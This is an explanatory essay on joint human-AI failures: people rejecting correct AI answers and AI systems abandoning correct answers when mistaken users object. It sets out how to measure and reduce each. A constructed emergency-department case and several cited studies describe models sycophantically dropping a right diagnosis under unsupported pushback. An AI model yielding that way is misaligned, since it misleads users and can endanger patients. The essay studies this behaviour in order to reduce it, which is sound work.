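# When people reject correct AI answers and AI gives in to mistaken people: measuring and reducing the joint failure

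## What the failure is and why its two halves belong together

People now consult AI systems before settling on a diagnosis, a quiz answer or the cause of a software fault. Sometimes the AI is right and the person disagrees, but the final answer is still wrong, either because the person rejected the AI's answer or because the AI dropped it when the person objected. Early research on decision aids focused mostly on the opposite problem, people following a faulty machine. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, argues that the accuracy of newer systems has changed the question to what happens when the AI is right and the human disagrees.

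### A constructed case

In an invented case, a 61-year-old man with high blood pressure comes to an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back. His electrocardiogram shows small, nonspecific changes, and a blood marker of heart damage is slightly above normal. A nurse has noted that his blood pressure is 25 points lower in one arm than in the other. The physician diagnoses a heart attack and plans to give heparin, a drug that keeps blood from clotting. She enters the notes into the hospital's AI system and asks for its assessment. The system correctly puts aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, first and recommends a scan before any heparin, which could make bleeding from the tear fatal.

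The physician objects that dissection is rare and that the blood marker fits a heart attack, neither of which is new information. In one version, the system replies that her reading is more convincing, moves heart attack to the top of its list and leaves out the scan. She gives the heparin. In the other version, the system keeps dissection first and points to the difference between the arms. She has seen such tools raise rare diagnoses before, so she dismisses this one and gives the heparin. The patient receives the same wrong treatment either way, and an audit of final diagnoses alone could not distinguish the two versions.

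Medical studies provide some evidence of both halves of the failure. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran simulated consultations on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When a language model had picked the correct diagnosis, they presented it with a clinician's argument for an incorrect one, and some models switched almost every time. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study, examined physicians who answered clinical consultations with an AI assistant. A review of all the transcripts found that the physicians had left out many appropriate recommendations the assistant had supplied. The assisted physicians scored below the best models working alone. Had they included everything the assistant supplied, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant. Some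 of the omissions may have been oversights rather than rejections, so the study is stronger evidence that good advice went unused than that physicians deliberately dismissed it.

### Four errors in two kinds of case

The person and the AI can each err in two directions, which gives four errors. The rows of the table differ in who was right before the exchange began.

| Who is right at the start | Error by the person | Error by the AI |
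|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | **Wrong override**: rejects the AI's correct answer and settles on a wrong one | **Wrong yielding**: gives up its correct answer for the person's incorrect one |
| Only the person | **Over-reliance**: accepts the AI's wrong answer | **Stubbornness**: refuses the person's correct answer |

The words "yielding" and "stubbornness" describe what a system's replies do and imply nothing about motives.

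Wrong override and wrong yielding both happen when only the AI is right, and in both the mistaken person's view gets more weight than it has earned. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes the AI's error in nearly these terms, as a user's assertion counting for more than its evidence warrants. The physician who dismisses the system gives her own assertion too much weight in the same way. In the bottom row, the AI's view gets too much weight. An intervention that simply shifts weight from the person to the AI will therefore reduce the errors in the top row and add to those in the bottom row, unless somebody can tell the two kinds of case apart. Lopez and colleagues found a pattern of this sort among models. The "conformist" ones accepted correction and gave up right answers equally readily, while the "dogmatic" ones resisted both good and bad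 arguments.

Other papers use different terms. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls wrong override "incorrect self-reliance", and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) includes it under "under-reliance". Lopez and colleagues call the rate of wrong yielding "susceptibility" and its complement "resilience". They define "corrigibility" as the share of initially wrong diagnoses that a model corrects after a sound argument, so a stubborn model has low corrigibility.

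To count any of the four, an evaluator has to know what each party would have answered alone. For the AI, this takes a separate run without the person's opinion. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement with a false claim only where the model answers a neutral question correctly, since otherwise the model may not have had a correct answer to abandon. The person's own answer is harder to establish because, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, people in many workplaces see the AI's recommendation before they have formed a view, which leaves no independent judgement to compare.

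Standard ways of recording outcomes can also hide wrong yielding. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts outcomes into eight patterns according to whether the person's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision are right or wrong. Wrong override appears as "detrimental self-reliance", in which the person is wrong, the AI is right and the final decision is wrong. The scheme has a single entry for the AI, so it cannot record an answer that changes midway. In the version of the case where the system gives way, an evaluator who records the system's first answer will classify the outcome as the physician's self-reliance and miss the system's change of answer. An evaluator who records the last answer will mark all three entries wrong, a pattern that Campagner and colleagues associate with complacency towards automation.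 The physician would then count as having trusted the system too easily, despite having argued it out of the right answer.

### Algorithm aversion, sycophancy and complementarity

*Algorithm aversion* is a preference for human over algorithmic judgement that persists even where the algorithm is known to be more accurate. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and found that algorithms outperformed people, yet experts and lay people went on preferring human forecasts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this preference. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same three researchers, used the term more narrowly for people's failure to use algorithms after learning that they are imperfect. Aversion is an attitude, while wrong override is an event in a single case, so the physician might admire the system and still overrule it because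 she feels sure about this patient.

*Sycophancy*, in AI research, is a system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The word comes from the Greek for "fig" and "to show". *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Athenian rules on fig exports, where it came to mean people who used false accusations for personal gain. Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), an early use of the term in writing on AI risk, compares training an AI to an eight-year-old heir hiring someone to run a company. The applicants include saints, schemers, and sycophants who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Batzner and colleagues credit Ethan Perez and co-authors with introducing the term in 2022 for a bias that results from training on human approval. The usual definition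 now comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which describes sycophancy as responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. Wrong yielding is one form of sycophancy. Empty praise is another, and it can occur without any disagreement.

*Complementarity* means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) called it complementary performance in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Campagner and colleagues require both Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X), where X is the truth, H is the person's answer, A is the AI's answer and F is the final decision. Schoeffer and colleagues require only the first condition, that the decision be better than it would be without the human.

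Pairs often miss this standard. In-Mind uses the German verb *verschlimmbessern* ("to badbetter") for people who do better with an accurate AI than without it but still do worse than the AI alone. The standard is attainable, though. In the quiz games of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams got 81.7% of the questions right, while people working alone got slightly more than a third and a perfect choice of the best AI on the team for each question would have got about three quarters.

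### Where the definitions are hard to apply

Suppose the physician had objected that a scan from an hour ago, which the system never received, shows an intact aorta. If she is right about the scan, only her answer is correct, and the case moves to the bottom row. The system should then change its answer, and refusing would be stubborn. Meehl called these "broken leg" cases, after a formula that predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema but fails the week he breaks his leg.

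The case is more awkward if she is honestly mistaken because the scan belongs to another patient. The system then drops a correct answer on what looks like good evidence. Shapira and colleagues hold that an update should be judged by the support available at the time, not by how it turns out, and this seems right as a judgement of the system's conduct. But the pair has still lost the correct answer, and anyone measuring the harm has to count that loss. The practical course is to count wrong yielding by outcome and record separately whether the objection carried new information. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into their test in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They use "unsupported-yielding" for a model that abandons a correct answer when a message merely disputes it, and "rational-updating" for a model that corrects a wrong answer after receiving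 a relevant reference note.

Questions of taste or values have no answer key, so none of the four errors can occur in answering them. One example is whether the patient would rather risk an early death at home than spend months in hospital. Sycophancy can still occur if it is defined broadly enough. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call a response sycophantic if it shifts towards a cue from the user, such as a stated belief, and the shift damages its grounding, balance or willingness to correct. The response need not be factually wrong. Other studies have applied the word to support for users' political views and for their conduct in personal quarrels, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) recounts. These may be real harms, but an accuracy figure cannot include them. Many value questions do contain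 a factual part that an evaluator can score, such as the patient's chance of surviving without treatment.

Finally, the physician may consider the system's argument, decide on heparin, and tell the system to draft the order. The system does so but adds that dissection remains the more likely diagnosis. It has complied with a decision without wrongly yielding, because its stated answer has not changed. If the decision is wrong, the error is a wrong override. The distinction matters because developers want this kind of compliance. Anthropic asks that its Claude models not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes models that follow instructions from the company, developers and users even when some people might disagree with the result. A system can meet both demands without ever calling a wrong diagnosis right. If evaluators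 scored compliance as yielding, they would push developers towards systems that refuse instructions.

It can be hard to tell from a transcript whether a model has given in or is only being polite. The grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) offer a workable rule. A polite opening does not count against a model that goes on to correct the user, but telling the user they are right and then explaining why they are wrong often does, because the explicit agreement misleads. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) also reports that a model may object to an unsafe shortcut and later agree to it. An evaluator should therefore score the last answer the system states, and ask for it again if the order of the drafts leaves it unclear.

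### The case for keeping the halves apart

One could accept all of this and still treat the two errors as separate subjects, because they have different causes and different people are responsible for addressing them. In-Mind attributes overrides to people's need to feel useful, their low opinion of the systems, and their tendency to trust human judgement more readily. It adds that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which makes simply approving the machine's answer feel wrong to the person responsible. These causes are for users and employers to address.

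AI's tendency to give in to mistaken users seems to come from the training that turns models into assistants, which only developers control. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 open models at successive stages of training. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models, which have only learned to predict text, but present in every version that had gone through the later assistant training.

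The objection is right about causes but less convincing about who is responsible for fixing each half. Sharma and colleagues found that people judging AI responses are more likely to prefer one that matches the user's views, so human preferences help produce the yielding that developers then have to remove. Hospitals can rarely retrain a model, but they can change its prompt, and Lopez and colleagues recovered much of the accuracy lost to misleading clinicians that way.

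The stronger reply is that neither a developer nor a hospital can work out how much its own repair would help without knowing how often the other error occurs. Take 100 invented cases in which only the AI is right and the physician objects every time. The system gives up its answer in 40. It holds to its answer in the other 60, and she dismisses half of those, so the pair loses 70 cases. If the developer stops the system from yielding at all, but she still dismisses half of the answers it holds to, the pair loses 50 cases. That repair saves only 20 of the 40 yielded cases. If the hospital instead persuades her to accept every answer the system holds to, that saves 30 cases, but the 40 yielded cases are still lost. The two repairs together save all 70, which is 20 more than the sum of their separate effects.

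Even these figures assume that the physician's behaviour stays the same when the system's changes. Lopez and colleagues note that clinicians get little feedback on whether a model's agreement reflects a real reassessment or only alignment with their stated view. If the system has always given way to her, she may have come to treat its agreement as confirmation. Once it stops giving way, she might look again at the patient, or she might decide that the system has become rigid and dismiss it more often.

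## Measuring how often people reject a correct AI

An evaluator has to count cases to find out whether a physician looks at the patient again or dismisses the AI. The count starts from the answers the physician and the AI each give alone.

### The procedure in order

1. The person answers each case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI answers the same cases, in the same format, without seeing the person's answer.
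3. The evaluator scores both answers against a reliable reference that neither party influenced, such as a laboratory's tissue diagnosis.
4. The evaluator sorts the cases into four groups: both right, only the AI right, only the person right, neither right.
5. The person sees the AI's recorded answer and gives a final one.
6. In each group where exactly one party was right, the evaluator counts how often the person moved to the AI's answer.

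Step 4 gives three shares of all cases: B (both right), A (only the AI right) and H (only the person right). The AI's accuracy alone is B + A, and the person's is B + H. Step 6 gives two acceptance rates:

h = AI-only-right cases in which the person adopts the AI's answer ÷ all AI-only-right cases

f = human-only-right cases in which the person adopts the AI's answer ÷ all human-only-right cases

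A perfect judge of advice would have h = 1 and f = 0. The rate of wrong override is 1 − h, and the rate of over-reliance is f. Many papers report the same quantities under other names. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces two measures from Schemmer and colleagues (2023): "relative AI reliance", which equals h, and "relative self-reliance", which equals 1 − f on yes-or-no questions. With more than two options, relative self-reliance can differ from 1 − f, because a person can abandon a right answer for one that the AI never suggested. Neither h nor f includes cases in which the person and the AI give different wrong answers, since swapping one wrong answer for another doesn't change accuracy.

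A language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, took the most common of five answers as the model's answer. In step 5, the person should see a recorded answer rather than hold a live conversation, because a live system might give in when challenged, and the evaluator would then be measuring wrong override and wrong yielding together.

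Errors in the reference answers distort the smallest group most. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases, only the AI is right in 20 and only the person is right in 2, and that the reference answer is wrong at random one time in ten. About two of the 20 cases will then be misclassified as cases where only the person was right. That group will hold about four cases, half of them misclassified. A person who sensibly took the AI's advice in those two cases would be counted as over-reliant.

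### What goes missing without the independent answer

Suppose an AI is right in 100 cases, and two clinicians who see its answer from the start both finish with 90 right. The first would have got those 90 right alone and rejected the AI's answer in the other ten. The second would have got only 50 right alone and accepted the AI's answer in 40 of the other 50. So h is 0% for the first and 80% for the second. An evaluator who has only the final answers can see that each clinician left ten correct recommendations unused, but can't calculate the rate at which either rejects correct advice without knowing how often they initially disagreed with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out that a case in which the person's first answer already matches the advice is no evidence of reliance.

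The rate at which people agree with an AI does not measure how often they reject its correct answers. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right on seven and a person follows seven of its recommendations, an agreement rate of 70%. If the person rejects the three wrong recommendations, all ten decisions are right. If the person instead rejects three correct ones, only four decisions are right.

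The person's independent answer also lets researchers compare the pair's result with that of the person alone, the AI alone, and the best possible combination of what each knew. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes access to the person's own prediction for this reason.

Most researchers who study the question collect a first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and 20 used this sequential design. However, 20 of the 22 recruited novices, and only two recruited experts or regular users of AI.

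Schoeffer and colleagues warn that asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's could make them harder to persuade, because they may anchor on their own. If so, h measured this way will be lower than h in a workplace where people see the AI's answer first, though an estimate that is somewhat too low is still more useful than none. The evaluator can check for this effect by showing some people the AI's answer straight away and comparing their final accuracy with everyone else's.

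### How often only the AI is right

The largest recent set of independent answers comes from Shi and colleagues, who collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The items resemble the work of checking AI systems, such as judging whether an assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which statements about a culture were true. Three people answered each item unaided, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

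The team defines two quantities. *Opportunity* is the share of items on which the human answer is right and the AI's is wrong, so that using the human answer would correct an error. *Risk* is the share on which the AI is right and the human answer wrong, so that the same choice would introduce one. These are H and A. The figures for Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, were:

| Outcome | Share of the 3,957 items |
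|---|---|
| Both right (B) | 49.8% |
| Only Sonnet right (A, "risk") | 15.5% |
| Only the human answer right (H, "opportunity") | 12.7% |
| Neither right | 22.0% |

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items and the human vote on 62.5%. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either party has it, would reach 78.0%, 12.7 points better than Sonnet. The two often failed on the same items, which limits this gain. If their errors had been unrelated, each party would have been the only one right on more than 20% of items.

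These shares come from a test designed to leave room for improvement. Shi and colleagues included a dataset only if a screening model scored below 70% on it, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that models already did too well. The model scored 95.8% on one rejected test, which involved finding hidden backdoors in code. In ordinary use, where a good system is right far more often, H would be smaller than 12.7%, and A could be larger or smaller depending on how much the people know.

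A, how often only Sonnet was right, also varied widely within the test. It was less than 4% on the held-out robot-safety items, where people did better than Sonnet, and over 50% on the 58 held-out items about bias and fairness. A is also lower when Sonnet is compared with a vote of three raters instead of individual raters. On the cultural questions, it was about 13% against the vote and about 22% against individuals. The comparison with individuals is fairer for a physician working alone. Anyone planning a study should therefore estimate A from a pilot with their own people and cases.

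The team also reports two mistakes that other evaluators could repeat. Some older responses were included in the unaided group by mistake, so on one dataset about seven people voted on each question in that group, compared with about three in the groups with AI help. Larger panels vote more accurately, and this difference in size alone reversed the apparent effect of the help. On the cultural questions, the program that read the answers dropped 25.8% of the unaided responses without warning because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It dropped only 0.08% in one of the assisted groups, where the interface controlled what people could enter.

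### How often people take correct advice

B, A and H show how much is at stake when people and AI disagree, but finding out what people do when they disagree requires showing them the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people made decisions with an AI's recommendation, to compare this arrangement with one in which a second person breaks ties. The data cover 1,229 people and 3,220 cases. Four of the datasets are medical (two on skin cancer, two on colonoscopy), and the others involve deepfake videos, news headlines, fake hotel reviews, the tone of beer and book reviews, and predictions of whether offenders would be arrested again.

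The AI was right in 77% of cases. Only the AI was right in 21%, and only the person in 13%. When the AI disagreed and was correct, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time (h = 0.34), so they rejected about two thirds of the correct advice that could have helped them. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, so f = 0.20.

It is tempting to read this as plain stubbornness, but people could reject two thirds of good advice for either of two reasons. They might be unable to tell good advice from bad, or they might be able to tell but demand too much before changing their minds. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. Correct advice is the signal and wrong advice is the noise. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle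 of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.34) is −0.41 and z(0.20) is −0.84. Then:

discrimination = z(h) − z(f) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

bias = −½ [z(h) + z(f)] = −½ (−0.41 − 0.84) = 0.63

Discrimination measures how well people separate correct from wrong advice. Someone who accepted both equally often would score 0. A score of 0.43 is poor because a person with that score, shown one correct and one wrong recommendation, would pick the correct one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

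Bias measures how readily people accept advice of any quality. Zero is neutral, negative values mean a tendency to accept, and 0.63 is a clear tendency to reject. If the same people became neutral but no better at judging advice, h would rise from 34% to about 58%, but f would also rise, from 20% to about 42%. In every 100 cases with the pool's values of A and H, they would gain about five correct answers and lose about three.

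Whether bias or poor discrimination is the main problem depends on the task. In the hotel-review data, the AI was 87% accurate and people did little better than chance, so accepting more of its advice, even indiscriminately, would have helped a great deal. In the book-review data, people were slightly more accurate than the AI (88% against 84%) and their bias was already close to neutral, so only better discrimination would have made much difference.

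The pooled rates are less reliable than they look. In six of the ten datasets, the same people answered with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could measure how often they changed their minds. In the other four, they had to infer acceptance by comparing separate groups. If 40% of unadvised people disagree with the AI on a case and 28% of advised people do, the estimated acceptance rate is 12/40, or 30%. This is a reasonable way to estimate h when nobody collected first answers, but it depends on the two groups being alike. The team also entered an acceptance rate of zero for cases where every unadvised person already agreed with the AI. Those cases provide no evidence about acceptance, and including them lowers the estimates.

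Most of the advisers were also weak by today's standards. They included a logistic regression, several image classifiers, and ChatGPT 3.5, which judged barely half of the news headlines correctly. People may well have learned to treat such advice with caution. The 34% is the best pooled estimate for people advised by systems of that quality, but it would be a mistake to apply it unchanged to a system that is right 95% of the time.

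### Two medical studies with very different rates

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, tested an AI of about that accuracy. Thirteen clinicians at a hospital in Seoul diagnosed 100 images of eardrums, then diagnosed them again three months later with the AI's answers shown. In the main diagnosis, which had three options, the AI was right on 95 images. The clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these (79.2%) and rejected it in 104. They were right in only 33 (31.7%) of the 104 rejections.

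Only about one in ten of the AI's opposing recommendations was wrong, so clinicians who rejected them at random would have been correct in about a tenth of cases. Although 31.7% is low, it therefore shows some skill.

The 79.2% also differs from h, because it mixes correct and wrong advice. The published counts imply that only the AI was right in 443 to 448 readings. Clinicians accepted its answer in 379 of those, so h was about 85%. Only the clinician was right in 41 to 46 readings, and 13 of those became wrong, so f was about 30%. Separating correct from wrong advice matters most for the three professors. They accepted 65.8% of all opposing recommendations, which makes them look much more resistant than the residents, but they were often right to resist. Their h was about 78%.

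The second study, *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), reports a figure that seems to describe much the same thing. In the study, 22 endoscopists looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can become cancerous. The AI marked suspicious areas with a coloured overlay. The paper reports that the endoscopists disregarded correct guidance in 15.95% of decisions, which seems low beside the two thirds in the pooled data.

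The difference comes almost entirely from the denominator. The 15.95% is 165 out of all 1,034 decisions, including the many in which doctor and AI agreed from the start. In 11 of the 165, the doctor started with the right answer and abandoned it even though the AI agreed. The other 154 are wrong overrides, out of the 240 decisions in which only the AI was right. Doctors therefore rejected correct opposing advice 64% of the time, so h was 36%, close to the pooled figure. In the 70 decisions in which only the doctor was right, doctors switched to the AI's wrong answer 20 times, so f was 29%.

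With the same denominators, the three sources compare as follows.

| | Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | Roser and colleagues, oesophagus | Yi and colleagues, middle ear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy alone | 77% | 85% | 95% |
| Only the AI right (A) | 21% | 23% | about 34% |
| Only the person right (H) | 13% | 7% | about 3% |
| Accepts correct advice (h) | 34% | 36% | about 85% |
| Accepts wrong advice (f) | 20% | 29% | about 30% |
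| Discrimination | 0.43 | 0.20 | about 1.6 |
| Bias | 0.63 | 0.46 | about −0.3 |

A large gap remains between the middle-ear study and the other two. The Seoul clinicians leaned slightly towards accepting advice and were much better at telling when it was right. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

One factor is how much more accurate the AI was than the people it advised. The Seoul clinicians were right in 64% of their first readings, compared with 95% for the AI, a gap of about 31 points. The gap was about 16 points in the oesophagus study and smaller still in the pooled data. People who notice that a system is usually right have good reason to accept more of its advice.

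The advice also looked different, since the clinicians in Seoul saw a plain diagnosis, while the oesophagus study used an overlay that sometimes flickered on and off. Roser and colleagues found that the overlay had been steady in 82% of the successful corrections but in only 37.5% of the changes for the worse. The flickering may have made correct advice look doubtful.

The cases differed too. Yi and colleagues kept only images on which two specialists fully agreed. This removed ambiguous images and may have left many whose correct diagnosis was easy to recognise once someone had named it. Roser's team chose videos covering every stage of the disease and took the true diagnosis from tissue samples, so its set could include lesions that look harmless on video.

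Timing is the difference that most affects what h means. The endoscopists watched the same videos in both rounds with no break to let them forget, so many would have remembered their first answer and perhaps felt committed to it. The Seoul clinicians had three months to forget theirs. Some of them will have changed their diagnosis because people do not always read an image the same way twice, or because they had learned something in the meantime. If the new diagnosis happened to match the AI's, the study counted it as acceptance. Direct evidence of such drift comes from 33 readings in which a clinician whose first diagnosis matched the AI's correct one gave a wrong diagnosis the second time, with the correct one on the screen. Drift was probably more common on images that had confused the clinicians the first time.

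The studies differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. From the table, I think drift inflates the 85% somewhat but doesn't explain the whole gap. A study with a long interval can measure drift by having some clinicians repeat the task without the AI and counting how often they switch to the right answer.

Experience may matter as well, but neither study provides enough evidence to tell. In the oesophagus study, the four experts accepted 16 of 57 correct opposing recommendations (28%) and the 18 non-experts accepted 70 of 183 (38%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

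### How many cases a study needs

Only cases in which the AI alone is right contribute to h, and they are usually a minority. To estimate a proportion p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, a study needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e² cases. If h is near 34% and the evaluator wants it to within 5 points:

1.96² × 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 345

So the study needs about 345 cases in which only the AI is right. If these make up 21% of all cases, as in the pooled data, people have to work through about 1,640 cases in total.

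Over-reliance can be harder to measure. Estimating an f near 20% takes fewer relevant cases (about 246), but with H at 13%, finding that many takes about 1,890 cases in total. The problem grows as AI improves. In the middle-ear study, H was about 3%, and estimating f to within 5 points at that rate would take nearly 10,000 readings. The figure of about 30% given above for that study is based on the five images the AI got wrong. Thirteen clinicians looked at each, but five images are a very small sample of the mistakes an AI can make.

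The formula also assumes that cases are independent, which fails when the same person answers many of them, because one doctor may accept nearly everything and another almost nothing. Suppose 20 doctors each see 17 AI-only-right cases, and the correlation between two answers from the same doctor is 0.1. The usual correction multiplies the required number of cases by 1 + (17 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.6, raising it from 345 to about 900. At 17 cases each, that takes 53 doctors instead of 20. Recruiting more people helps more than giving the same people more cases. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis did not allow for correlation within clinicians, so their published intervals understate the uncertainty.

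An evaluator who cannot collect 1,640 cases can choose ones in which the AI is known to be right and people are often wrong. Estimating h then takes fewer cases, but A and H must come from a separate, unselected sample. The selection may also change how people behave. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people soon relied too much on highly accurate automation and too little on less accurate automation. If the AI is right in nearly every disagreement participants see, they may start accepting its advice more often than they would at work. The safest course is to add enough cases in which the AI is wrong to make its accuracy roughly match what users will see in practice.

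## Finding out why people reject correct advice

A low h shows that people reject correct advice but not why, and the right fix depends on the reason. The physician who dismissed the warning of aortic dissection might have lost trust in the system after an earlier mistake. She might favor her own opinion over anyone else's, whether human or machine. She might have misjudged how much the system's answer added to what she already knew, or she might have had a good reason to reject it. Each of these explanations produces a different pattern in the data.

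### Loss of trust after seeing an error

Dietvorst and colleagues tested this explanation in five experiments and named the effect algorithm aversion. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used eight facts about each applicant to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Before the paid round, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a second made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

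People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the student task, and 90–97% more on a second task about airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model do better than the human. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments.

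Some of the lost confidence was justified. In one airline experiment, the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 US states exactly right, but it could rank only six. People who had seen it perform lowered their estimate to about 15, which was still too high. Their mistake was switching to forecasts with nearly twice the error. They also judged the model more harshly than themselves. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments, while seeing a human's results lowered confidence in the human in only one.

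The people in these experiments were choosing a forecasting method in advance, usually for a whole batch of cases, rather than rejecting a particular answer. The experiments are therefore better evidence about who will adopt a system than about h. An evaluator can look for the same effect in h by comparing each person's acceptance rates before and after they learn of an AI error with the rates of colleagues who saw no error in the same period. If lost trust is the cause, people should accept both right and wrong advice less often after the error, even on cases very different from the one the AI got wrong.

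In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also dislike being unable to adjust a model's forecasts. In an experiment with 288 people, 32% of those who had to take the forecasts unchanged or not at all chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a later experiment, 71% chose a model they could adjust by up to 10 points, 68% chose one they could adjust by up to 2, and 47% chose one they couldn't adjust. This helps explain why people resist systems that impose an answer, but it explains less about why a physician would reject advice they were always free to ignore.

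### Experiments that found the opposite

Other researchers have found people favouring algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and changed only the label on it. They measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and moves to 153 has moved half the distance to the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed how heavy someone was from a photograph. They gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. They also gave more weight to the algorithm when forecasting song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers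 to predict the attraction result, the researchers on average expected aversion to the algorithm.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Nobody in Logg's experiments saw the algorithm make a mistake before using its advice. People in Dietvorst's control groups hadn't seen a mistake either, and they favoured the model or were roughly indifferent. When Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without showing anyone's past performance, 66% of people chose the model over themselves. Only 47% did in the version where Dietvorst's team told people the model's average error and didn't let them adjust its estimates. The samples and procedures differed, but merely stating that a model is imperfect may put some people off.

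The other main difference is what people could choose instead of the model. In Logg's airline experiment, 88% chose the model over another participant's estimate, while 66% chose it over their own. Much apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be attachment to one's own judgement.

Whether people prefer AI or humans also depends on the type of task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI (d = 0.27, where d is a difference in standard deviations) when it seemed more capable than humans and the task seemed not to need personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan explains that coders judged capability and the need for personal treatment from each study's setting, so the result describes kinds of task more than individual participants' beliefs. Another large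 meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found a small average aversion to AI among consumers (d = −0.21) that had almost disappeared in the most recent years.

A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but not when they only judged its quality. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, likewise found no aversion among people evaluating answers to economic questions. A survey in which doctors rate an AI's answers highly is therefore weak evidence that the doctors will follow them. Because these meta-analyses compare preferences for AI and human sources, they can't show how often people reject correct advice.

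### Preferring one's own opinion to anybody's

People discount human advice too. Averaging one's own estimate with that of a randomly chosen person usually gives the most accurate result, which means a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only 30–35% of the way. (Weight on advice is not the same as h. An average of one third could mean that everybody moves a third of the way, or that a third of people adopt the advice completely.)

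One experiment shows how someone can prefer algorithms and still underuse them. The human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the person's, 0.34 compared with 0.24, but the ideal weights were 1 and 0.5, so they underweighted the algorithm's advice by more.

Expertise can make people more likely to discount advice. Logg's team compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, and the professionals heavily discounted advice from both sources. They were less accurate than the lay participants when given algorithmic advice, though the comparison covered only three forecasts. The evidence on clinicians is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues,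 2026) reviewed 45 studies, ten of which examined expertise and clinicians' decisions. Five found that experts followed AI less often than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship.

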